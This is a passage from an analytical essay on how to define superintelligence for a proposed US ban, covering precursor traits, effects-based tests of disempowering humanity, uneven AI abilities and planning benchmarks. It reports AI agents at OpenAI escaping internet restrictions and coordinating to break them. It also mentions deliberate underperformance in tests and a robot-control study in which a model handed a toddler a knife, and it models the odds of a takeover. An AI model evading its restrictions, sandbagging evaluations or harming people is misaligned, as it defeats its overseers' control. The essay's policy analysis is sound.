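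The sponsors use a much simpler test for the temporary pause. According to Stan, the pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach this total in about 29 days. The threshold is an excellent operational definition because a regulator can check the figure from a company's records. Its construct validity is weaker, because better methods let developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

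### The precursor list

The bill goes further than banning superintelligence itself. It also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Accounts in the magazine Reason and in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identify five of them:

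- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" (practical help) to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also mentions subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability that the bill would ban, and this may well be the sixth.

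Some items are much easier to test than others. To measure uplift, researchers can give the same laboratory tasks to people with and without the system and compare the results. Deceiving humans is much harder to test. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing false statement if a user asks it to play a swindler, so the item, read literally, covers nearly all of them. If deception requires an intention to mislead, a question taken up later, the item may cover very few. Self-modification could also mean anything from an assistant editing its own file of notes to a system rewriting the program it runs on. Manipulation is not among the five items, although European law restricts some uses of AI to manipulate people.

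### Other definitions and three test cases

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a milder bill a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme must look at systems that could work unsupervised for long stretches, do at least as well as people at most kinds of thinking, and "potentially" alter themselves to escape human control. This definition combines performance with a consequence, the loss of control. The conditions are joined by "and", so a clever system that cannot work alone for long falls outside the definition. "Potentially" weakens the last condition a good deal, since few people could rule out that potential in a complicated program.

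In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes in support of another Sanders bill. The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a definition by performance with a high bar. The Statement called for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. This condition reflects the signatories' concern with consequences, because it depends on what people can control as well as on how able the system is. By contrast, the ban on superintelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is permanent.

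Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators have a bill with the same aim. The bill's drafters face the same choice between a standard based on performance and one based on effects.

Three cases show how far the definitions differ. The first is a chess engine that beats every human player. The second is a current frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems now in use. The third is a hypothetical system that outperforms every expert at every cognitive task but runs on a sealed computer with no network connection and nobody to read its output.

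| Definition | Chess engine | Current frontier model | Sealed super-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Act, performance clause in the summary | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| Ban Act, performance clause as introduced | No | Depends on which humans and how one counts domains | Yes |
| Ban Act, disempowerment clause | No | Probably not | Depends on whether the seal counts |
| Ban Act, precursor list | No, unless learning counts as self-modification | Probably yes | Yes |
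| Hawley-Blumenthal Act | No | Unclear | Unclear, as it cannot act while sealed |
| 2025 Statement | No | No | Yes |

The chess engine poses almost no problem. The one possible exception is an engine that improves by playing against itself, which in a sense modifies its own functions, though a sensible court would presumably ignore this.

The definitions give every possible answer on whether the frontier model is a superintelligence, so people who argue over whether superintelligence already exists may only have different texts in mind. The Statement fairly clearly excludes the model. A system that significantly outperformed everyone at essentially everything would be better than people at setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. People still do both jobs in AI research, where progress has been fast, according to the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute,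 a British government body that tests advanced AI.

A super-expert sealed off from the world would clearly be superintelligent by any standard of performance. The effects view, unlike the others, would not count it as superintelligent, because it cannot affect anyone.

### Does the ban catch human-level AI?

Critics of the performance clause object that it erases the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. Any AGI would match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a ban based on the summary would cover it as well as superintelligence, which is far more advanced. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's definition already covered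 a product on sale.

The introduced wording answers part of this objection because it excludes systems that only equal people. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders likewise wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence". But a system that beats people by one per cent in most domains would still qualify, and that is a much smaller advantage than Good and later writers meant by superintelligence.

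A defender of the bill could reply that the margin matters less than it seems, because software only slightly better than a person can run as a million copies at once, without sleeping. Bostrom would count a large enough group of such copies as a collective superintelligence. This is a serious point, but it concerns numbers and speed, so a drafter who accepted it would write those into the definition instead of lowering the standard for a single system.

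### Do the precursors describe systems already in use?

In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the precursor list would outlaw today's leading models. Schlangen's main evidence came from the sponsors, who had said in a September press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, and either is enough to outlaw a model. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer could risk prison by ignoring an obvious chance that a model had one of the listed traits.

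The evidence on AI research mostly supports Schlangen. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that progress at Anthropic on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic itself had said only that it might "imminently"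 reach it. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.)

The word "automate" is still open to dispute. Schlangen thinks it needs no further qualification, but automating 26 per cent of a process is not automating all of it, and the item seems to concern AI research as a whole. "Greatly accelerate" is harder to dispute, because a doubling is great by most standards. Even so, it is odd to attribute the doubling to the model alone, because Anthropic's researchers and chips also contributed to it. Someone with one laptop could not accelerate anything with the same model.

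Neither sponsor appears to have answered these objections directly, but some of their statements bear on them. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the bill's scope, but the objection concerns the most capable general-purpose models. He has also said that AI models are already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". On that view, the list would be intended to cover some current systems.

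The rest of the bill makes such a broad reading hard to accept. After the pause, companies could apply for a federal charter to build and sell advanced AI, but if every leading model already has a forbidden trait, the new department would have hardly any advanced systems to license. The sponsors must therefore either intend a narrower list than they wrote or expect developers to remove these traits from their models. The summary does give the department the task of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Developers could conceivably remove weapons knowledge, but it is much harder to imagine them removing research skill, because a model can hardly lose it without becoming worse at programming and mathematics.

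Casar has suggested a narrower approach, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. The introduced bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and, according to Reason, never defines it. The AI Security Institute explains it as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. Under that definition, today's systems would be legal and the rule would still apply before a superintelligence existed. But because it spares systems that are useful now, it would apply late, perhaps only months before. Any warning sign that comes early enough to help will sometimes appear in systems that never become dangerous. This supports having a list of precursors, but it more strongly supports making each one trigger an inspection rather than a prison sentence.

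### Overwhelming superintelligence

Some writers on AI safety would rather drop the contested word and use a separate term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI that could out-think humanity as a whole, rather than just any individual human. People might keep the less capable kind under control if they were careful, but they could not expect to control an overwhelming superintelligence, and any difference between its aims and theirs could be fatal.

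The proposers chose a clumsy phrase partly because marketers are unlikely to adopt it. People had begun to use "superintelligence" for models that were brilliant at some programming tasks and unreliable elsewhere, and the proposers thought it futile to defend a short, glamorous word against such uses. Their pessimism looks justified, since an executive order has now applied "super intelligence" to spam filters.

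Other safety writers soon noticed a flaw in the term. Whether a system can overwhelm a society depends on both of them. A moderately clever system could overwhelm a society with careless security, while a much cleverer one might fail against a society that had prepared. "Overwhelming" therefore describes a relation between a system and its surroundings, but "superintelligence" sounds like a property of the system. One critic preferred "takeover-capable AI", which doesn't imply any particular level of intelligence and is very close to the disempowerment clause.

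Another critic distinguished systems that nobody could control from systems that could build an uncontrollable one, given some months and a great deal of computing power. The difference matters for policy because people can contain the second kind by denying it chips. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid both kinds. Its disempowerment clause covers uncontrollable systems, and its precursor list covers systems that might lead to them.

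It is also hard to say what counts as one system. A company may run a hundred thousand copies of a model, none of them dangerous alone. If the copies can coordinate, it seems right to judge them by what they could do together, but then whether the model is legal depends partly on how many copies are in use.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the separation further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that the thing to worry about is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, but tools, institutions and shared knowledge have enormously increased human power. So power can increase without any increase in inborn intelligence. Intelligence can also exist without power, as the sealed super-expert shows.

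Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who predict catastrophe usually go from great capability to great power without defending the step. Sanders did this when he made his case for the bill to the Associated Press, asking whether anyone really wants a superintelligence that, once smarter than human beings, "could act independently of human control". Being smarter doesn't by itself give a system a bank account, an internet connection or permission to act. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to concentrate on what they allow AI systems to do, with methods that engineers already use: monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each program only the access it needs. They also expect businesses to want this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

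The distinction is correct, and drafters should respect it. How reassuring it is depends on how easily a capable system can acquire power that nobody gave it. Hacking and persuasion are ways to do this, so some abilities can easily be turned into power. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. This is strong evidence against assuming that a system's access will stay within the limits its developer sets, or that commercial incentives are enough to keep it there. It is much weaker evidence that such systems could keep power once people tried to take it back.

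The sealed super-expert is also less safe than the table suggests. Nobody would pay for a machine whose answers no one could read, and once engineers read its output and act on it, the system has some power through them. A regulator can therefore limit a useful system's access to the world but not eliminate it.

### Why nobody can run the full test

This leads to the main difficulty for the effects view. Let P(s, a, d) be the probability that a system *s* would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried, given access *a* and defences *d*. The disempowerment clause applies to systems with "sufficient capabilities", as though P depended on *s* alone, but applying it also requires values for *a* and *d*, which can be chosen in several ways.

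A court could ask what the system would do under the conditions at the time. Then a security update could make an illegal system legal, and the discovery of a new flaw in hospital software could make a legal system illegal, even though nobody had changed the system itself. Its developer could hardly know in advance whether it would be legal. A court could instead ask what the system would do under the most favourable conditions possible, but that would make the clause far too broad, since even a mediocre planner might succeed if somebody gave it nuclear launch codes and switched off every safeguard.

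The most promising option is to fix reference conditions in the law, such as an ordinary user's internet access, a budget of a million dollars and the computer defences of a stated year. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence fixes the technology of 2010 for a similar reason. But the choice of conditions affects the result, much as the choice of reference machine does in the Legg-Hutter measure. Suppose one system excels at hacking and has a 10 per cent chance of success against present defences, while another excels at persuasion and has a 5 per cent chance. If the regulator assumes better-protected computers, the first system's chance might fall to 1 per cent while the second's stays the same, which would reverse their ranking. Legislators can at least understand and debate these conditions, unlike a choice between universal computers.

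Even with the conditions fixed, no one can carry out the test in full, because a positive result would be the disempowerment of humanity, the catastrophe that the law exists to prevent. Evaluators have to test parts of the task instead, such as breaking into a practice network or persuading volunteers, and use the results to estimate whether the system could do the whole task.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and the system has a 50 per cent chance at each, based on tests. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the system can try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to about 27 per cent. But a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later ones hopeless, or the system might learn from it and find later ones easier. An evaluator can't determine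 which would happen by testing the steps separately.

Partial tests are also better at showing that a system can do something than that it cannot. A failure may mean that the testers gave poor instructions or too little time, or that the system did less than its best. A developer can therefore prove fairly easily that a model is dangerous, but would find it very hard to prove that it is safe. The effect of the disempowerment clause would depend heavily on who has to prove what, which the summary does not specify.

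## The view that there is no single scale

An evaluator who estimates a system's overall danger from partial tests has to assume that success at one task is evidence about others. This assumption often holds for people, since someone who can negotiate a treaty can nearly always load a washing machine. Supporters of the no-scale view think it fails badly for machines, because an AI system can be far better than any human at one task and worse than a child at another.

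### How uneven AI systems are

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how strong AI can be. Complexity theorists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with *n* true-or-false variables and a set of conditions that each mention three of them. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the worst cases need exponential time, so that adding some fixed number of variables would always double the work, however clever the method. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of its Claude model discovered an algorithm that also counts the solutions and whose running time has an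 exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

Language models controlling a robot can be reliable at some tasks and fail almost completely at others. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

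These results come from different companies' models, so they do not show that a single system is very good at mathematics but very bad at laundry. The robot test is better evidence of uneven ability, because the same model played every melody correctly but could not fill a washing machine. However, people load washing machines with their own hands, and a person who had to do it by writing code for a three-fingered robot might also fail.

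Models can be uneven in how safely they behave as well as in what they can do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but did much worse when they had to control a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. They do show that a model's good results in text can be a poor guide to how it behaves when it controls a robot.

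The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that people disagree about whether AGI exists because AI abilities have developed unevenly. If abilities had risen together, from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, a system would have met all the usual definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, some serious people say that AGI has arrived while others put it a decade or more away. Toner considers "superintelligence" just as fuzzy. The details of its definition matter to anyone drafting a ban, but she still finds the term useful in conversation, because today's AI is far enough from superintelligence that the details seldom matter there.

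### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the fullest philosophical case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that there is one right way to weight the environments. To score a system, somebody would have to sort everything it might do into types of task, decide how much each type matters and choose a formula for combining the results. One set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, would give a very different score. The dependence of Legg-Hutter scores on the choice of reference machine is a special case of this problem.

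They also doubt that general intelligence is one thing. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, but it is not obvious that they rely on the same ability. IQ scores may correlate with broader abilities in people, but that is evidence from one species. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this alone does not show that they can do whatever a person with the same score can do.

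Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest intelligence we have met, because it shares neither our biology nor our evolutionary history, and it gets its goals from its makers. A strange intelligence will probably make strange mistakes. For example, engineers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but we do not infer that people lack intelligence when they fall for optical illusions. Experiments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite also suggest that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that human eyes miss.

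They sensibly advise against judging a system's overall ability by one absurd failure or one brilliant success. The washing machine example should therefore not reassure anyone much, and the 3-SAT algorithm is not, by itself, evidence that a model could run a political campaign.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

A list of test scores can also mislead because it records only what a system can do now. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it acquires skills, and he defined intelligence as that efficiency. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at chess by building in knowledge or supplying enough training games. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing equally well, but one needed ten million games and the other a thousand. The program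 that needed only a thousand would cope far better with a new game.

Chollet's distinction matters when evaluators test for manipulation. If a model persuades few volunteers today, a test of present skill cannot show whether it would become an excellent persuader after a week of practice. Artificial Analysis's robot test partly addresses this limitation by letting models practise. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

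In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, build on Chollet's idea but reject generality as a goal. They argue that humans are not general either, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. For example, people admire Magnus Carlsen's chess only by comparison with other people's, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

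Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but so is every physical system limited in this way. If "general" applies to nothing, we still need a word for the difference between a person and a chess engine.

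They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks. This has a clear advantage over a checklist of abilities, because no one has to list every task in advance.

Comparing systems by how fast they learn still requires deciding how much each skill counts. One system may learn to code faster than another but learn to write more slowly, and which is ahead depends on the weight given to each skill. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined and say that others can settle it. A system that could learn to beat people at *any* human task would be extremely general by ordinary standards. It could also learn to deceive and manipulate better than people do, since humans do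 both.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument for specialisation partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. But the theorem gives problems with no pattern the same weight as any others, and the problems people care about share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

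The evidence from robots is mixed. In October 2026, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported on a simulated contest in which four general-purpose models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialist at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. A month later, two language models ranked ahead of every dedicated robot controller in an index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Specialised controllers may well remain better at some jobs, but a general model can evidently beat systems built only to control robots.

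### An exact definition without a scale

"Superintelligence" can be defined precisely even without a single scale. If one system does better than another at every task, it ranks higher overall however the tasks are weighted, so there is no need to choose weights.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses this idea in an economic model of firms that employ humans and AI. (Legg also co-invented the one-number measure.) Each worker in the model has a profile, with a number for each skill and another for coordination, the ability to work with others. An AI is "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every skill, and "superintelligent" if it dominates every possible mix of human abilities.

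In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill *x* and average writing skill *y*, 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*). This formula heavily penalises a weak skill, such as writing at a software company whose manuals are unreadable. The table adds four imaginary AI systems.

| Worker or team | Coding | Writing | Competence | Beats every human at both? |
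|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 1.8 | – |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | – |
| Coder and writer together | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| AI system A | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| AI system B | 6 | 6 | 6 | No |
| AI system C | 20 | 8 | 11.4 | No |
| AI system D | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

System A is more competent than either person alone but less competent than the pair, so comparing an AI with one human at a time can exaggerate its lead. System B beats the pair, but only because the formula averages their skills, as though both people did both jobs. If the coder only codes and the writer only writes, they produce 9 units of code and 9 of text. Two copies of B that divide the work in the same way produce 6 of each, while two copies of D produce 10 of each. Of these two systems, only B owes its superiority to an assumption about how teams work.

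System C has the highest competence in the table but is not supercompetent, because the writer is better at writing. The definition requires comparisons only within each skill, so it can be applied without deciding whether C or D is more intelligent, or how to weigh coding against writing.

For coding and writing, the requirement to dominate every mix of humans adds nothing to the requirement to beat every human. A team's average skill cannot exceed that of its best member, so D also beats every mix. The requirement matters because of coordination. In the example, a firm with average coordination *c* is most productive per worker at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which is 6 workers when *c* is 0.75 and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, a larger firm is always more productive per worker, without limit.

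Imas and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much coordination superintelligence requires. Their general definition requires only that the AI beat the best human coordinator, who scores 0.97, but in their worked example it must also exceed 1. System D, with a coordination score of 0.98, would be superintelligent by the general definition but only supercompetent by the worked example. A drafter could fix this with one sentence. It would be harder to agree on the list of skills, since an AI could fail on any skill added. It would also be harder to say how large the AI's lead must be, since a score of 9.01 would be enough to beat both specialists.

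Coordination seems to be a separate ability, not just a by-product of intelligence. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs came from coordination among agents rather than from single agents working for long stretches. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues on other grounds that technical skill and the ability to work within an organisation are distinct. It also separates that ability from proper conduct, because an agent may be excellent at getting the information it needs from colleagues but do so by breaching confidentiality.

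### Words made for people

Supporters of the no-scale view also worry about the words used for the abilities. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan warned against applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to language models as freely as we apply them to each other. If a bare model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it has produced the words most likely to come next in human writing. We expect much more of a person who knows this, for example that she would change her mind given good evidence against it.

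The words "wants" and "plans" bring similar expectations. If Maria wants a promotion, she will probably still want it tomorrow, give up some evenings for it and be disappointed if someone else gets it. A chess engine pursues victory more effectively than any person, but only until the game ends. Saying that the engine wants to win is harmless unless we infer that it would mind being switched off. Through inferences like this, people can easily assume that a superintelligence would have lasting goals of its own without defending that premise.

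Shanahan was writing mainly about models that only produced text. He allowed that such words might better suit a larger system that contained a model and could act and check what it said against the world, as today's agents do when they run code or steer a robot. One can also argue that "wants" is justified whenever it helps us predict what a system will do. That is reasonable, but a system may meet some of the expectations the word raises and not others, so evaluators should test them separately. They can interrupt a system and see whether it returns to its aim, or give it a new task and see whether it still pursues that aim. If it does only one of these, each test has a clear result, but there is no simple answer to whether the system wants what it was pursuing.

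### Whether the gaps will last

An AI can be superintelligent and still have uneven abilities. One that scored 500 at coding and 10 at writing would be far more lopsided than any person, but it would still beat everyone in the table at both. Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on one continuum, but they also expect jagged progress along it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains. The difference in design is not a strong reason to expect this. A pocket calculator works very differently from a brain, yet people do not do better than it at any kind of arithmetic. A different design makes a different profile of abilities likely, but it does not guarantee that any of those abilities will stay below the human level.

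The gaps may also close quickly. By August 2026 Anthropic had reported that frontier models could not control humanoid robots without a pretrained controller. In Artificial Analysis's test that November, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The two results are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic also found that results depend heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Playground has tracked five robot benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in three months. The remaining tasks, more than half, may be the hardest, but there is a considerable risk in assuming that robots will always be clumsier than people.

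Lasting gaps in AI's abilities would not make it safe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a warning by the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. A system that could not load a dishwasher might still be able to break into a power company's computers and persuade an employee to keep quiet about it. A law that applied only to systems better than humans in virtually every domain would not cover that system.

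## Can planning be told apart from memory and general skill?

A law that regulated dangerous abilities separately would need to define each one. Planning looks like the easiest of the four to define, because computer scientists have long had an exact definition of a plan. It is much harder to tell whether a system worked out a plan, remembered it, or applied a familiar method.

### The classical definition and two looser senses

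A classical planning task has four parts:

- A set of possible states. A state lists everything relevant that is true at one moment, for example that a truck is in Paris.
- A set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
- An initial state.
- A goal, which is a list of facts that must be true at the end.

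A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal is true, with every action's preconditions met when it is taken. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a package that has to get from Paris to London by truck. "Load, drive, unload" is a plan, but "drive, load, unload" is not, because the truck leaves the package behind and then has nothing to load. A program can check any proposed plan this way, without human judgment.

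The definition does not specify where the plan comes from, so a student who copies the solution from the back of the book hands in a valid plan without having planned anything.

People also use "planning" in two looser senses. One is looking ahead, which means choosing now for the sake of later steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly precise definition, in which a system looks ahead if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. The other sense is follow-through, keeping a long project on course despite interruptions and mistakes. Evaluators often measure something close to follow-through by the length of the tasks a system can finish. A builder who spends two years carrying out an architect's design needs a great deal of follow-through, even if the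 architect did most of the looking ahead.

The one-scale view depends on looking ahead, since the agent on the playground slide earned more only by comparing what would follow from each move. The effects view depends mostly on follow-through. A takeover plan copied from a novel would be as dangerous as an original one if the system could carry it out, although a system that only copied would probably cope worse when its victims did something unexpected. The no-scale view does not depend on any one sense of planning. It predicts that a system may be good at planning in one sense and bad at it in another, so a test of valid plans, for example, cannot replace a test of follow-through.

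### Renaming the blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning task that involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Textbooks and websites contain many solutions, which a language model may have memorized. *PlanBench* (2022), a planning benchmark by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, therefore includes a disguised version that gives the actions and properties unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, but leaves the logic unchanged. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for plans, but a system that relies on remembered wording should do worse.

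Early language models, including GPT-4, did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* even when the tasks were not disguised. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers). On the disguised tasks, o1 solved 247 of 600 after seeing one example, and 224 of 600 without an example when the new names were random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. The researchers still believed that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". That claim was about ordinary language models, which had done far worse than o1.

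Later models have surpassed these results. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, whereas *PlanBench* used at most five. They did not let the models use tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
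| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names changed, so it still relied considerably on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 per cent and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition. Newer models have replaced both, so the table is more likely to understate than to overstate what language models can now do.

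Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised the original domain behind the disguise in four of the eight domains. For instance, it worked out that a puzzle about meaningless strings was really Blocksworld. It never did so in the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its score much more in the domains it did not recognise. Its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. The domains differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that Gemini was mainly recalling solutions.

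Gemini may still have been recalling *recipes*. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This always works and requires hardly any looking ahead, but it can take far more moves than necessary. Suppose a tower has 100 blocks and the goal is to move the top block to the table and leave the rest stacked. One move is enough, but the recipe takes 99 moves to dismantle the tower and 98 to rebuild the rest. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. A test that required the shortest plan would reveal the use of this recipe, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans.

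### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased step by step. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. Just before the collapse, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Many people took the paper as proof that reasoning models cannot really reason.

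The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most argument. It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

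Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the larger puzzles tested how much a model could write. The main models in the Apple study could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writing out one move takes about ten. Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing of this reply.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for a full list | Fits in 64,000? |
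|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

With 13 disks or more, then, even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would have failed. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

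The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those with more than 12 disks. But it does not explain the collapse at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4 per cent of the limit. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they ran out of room, and suggests that they chose to stop early. Some did write that they were cutting the list short. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and a choice to stop early does not explain an illegal move.

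Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the previous one had reached. The answers were short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

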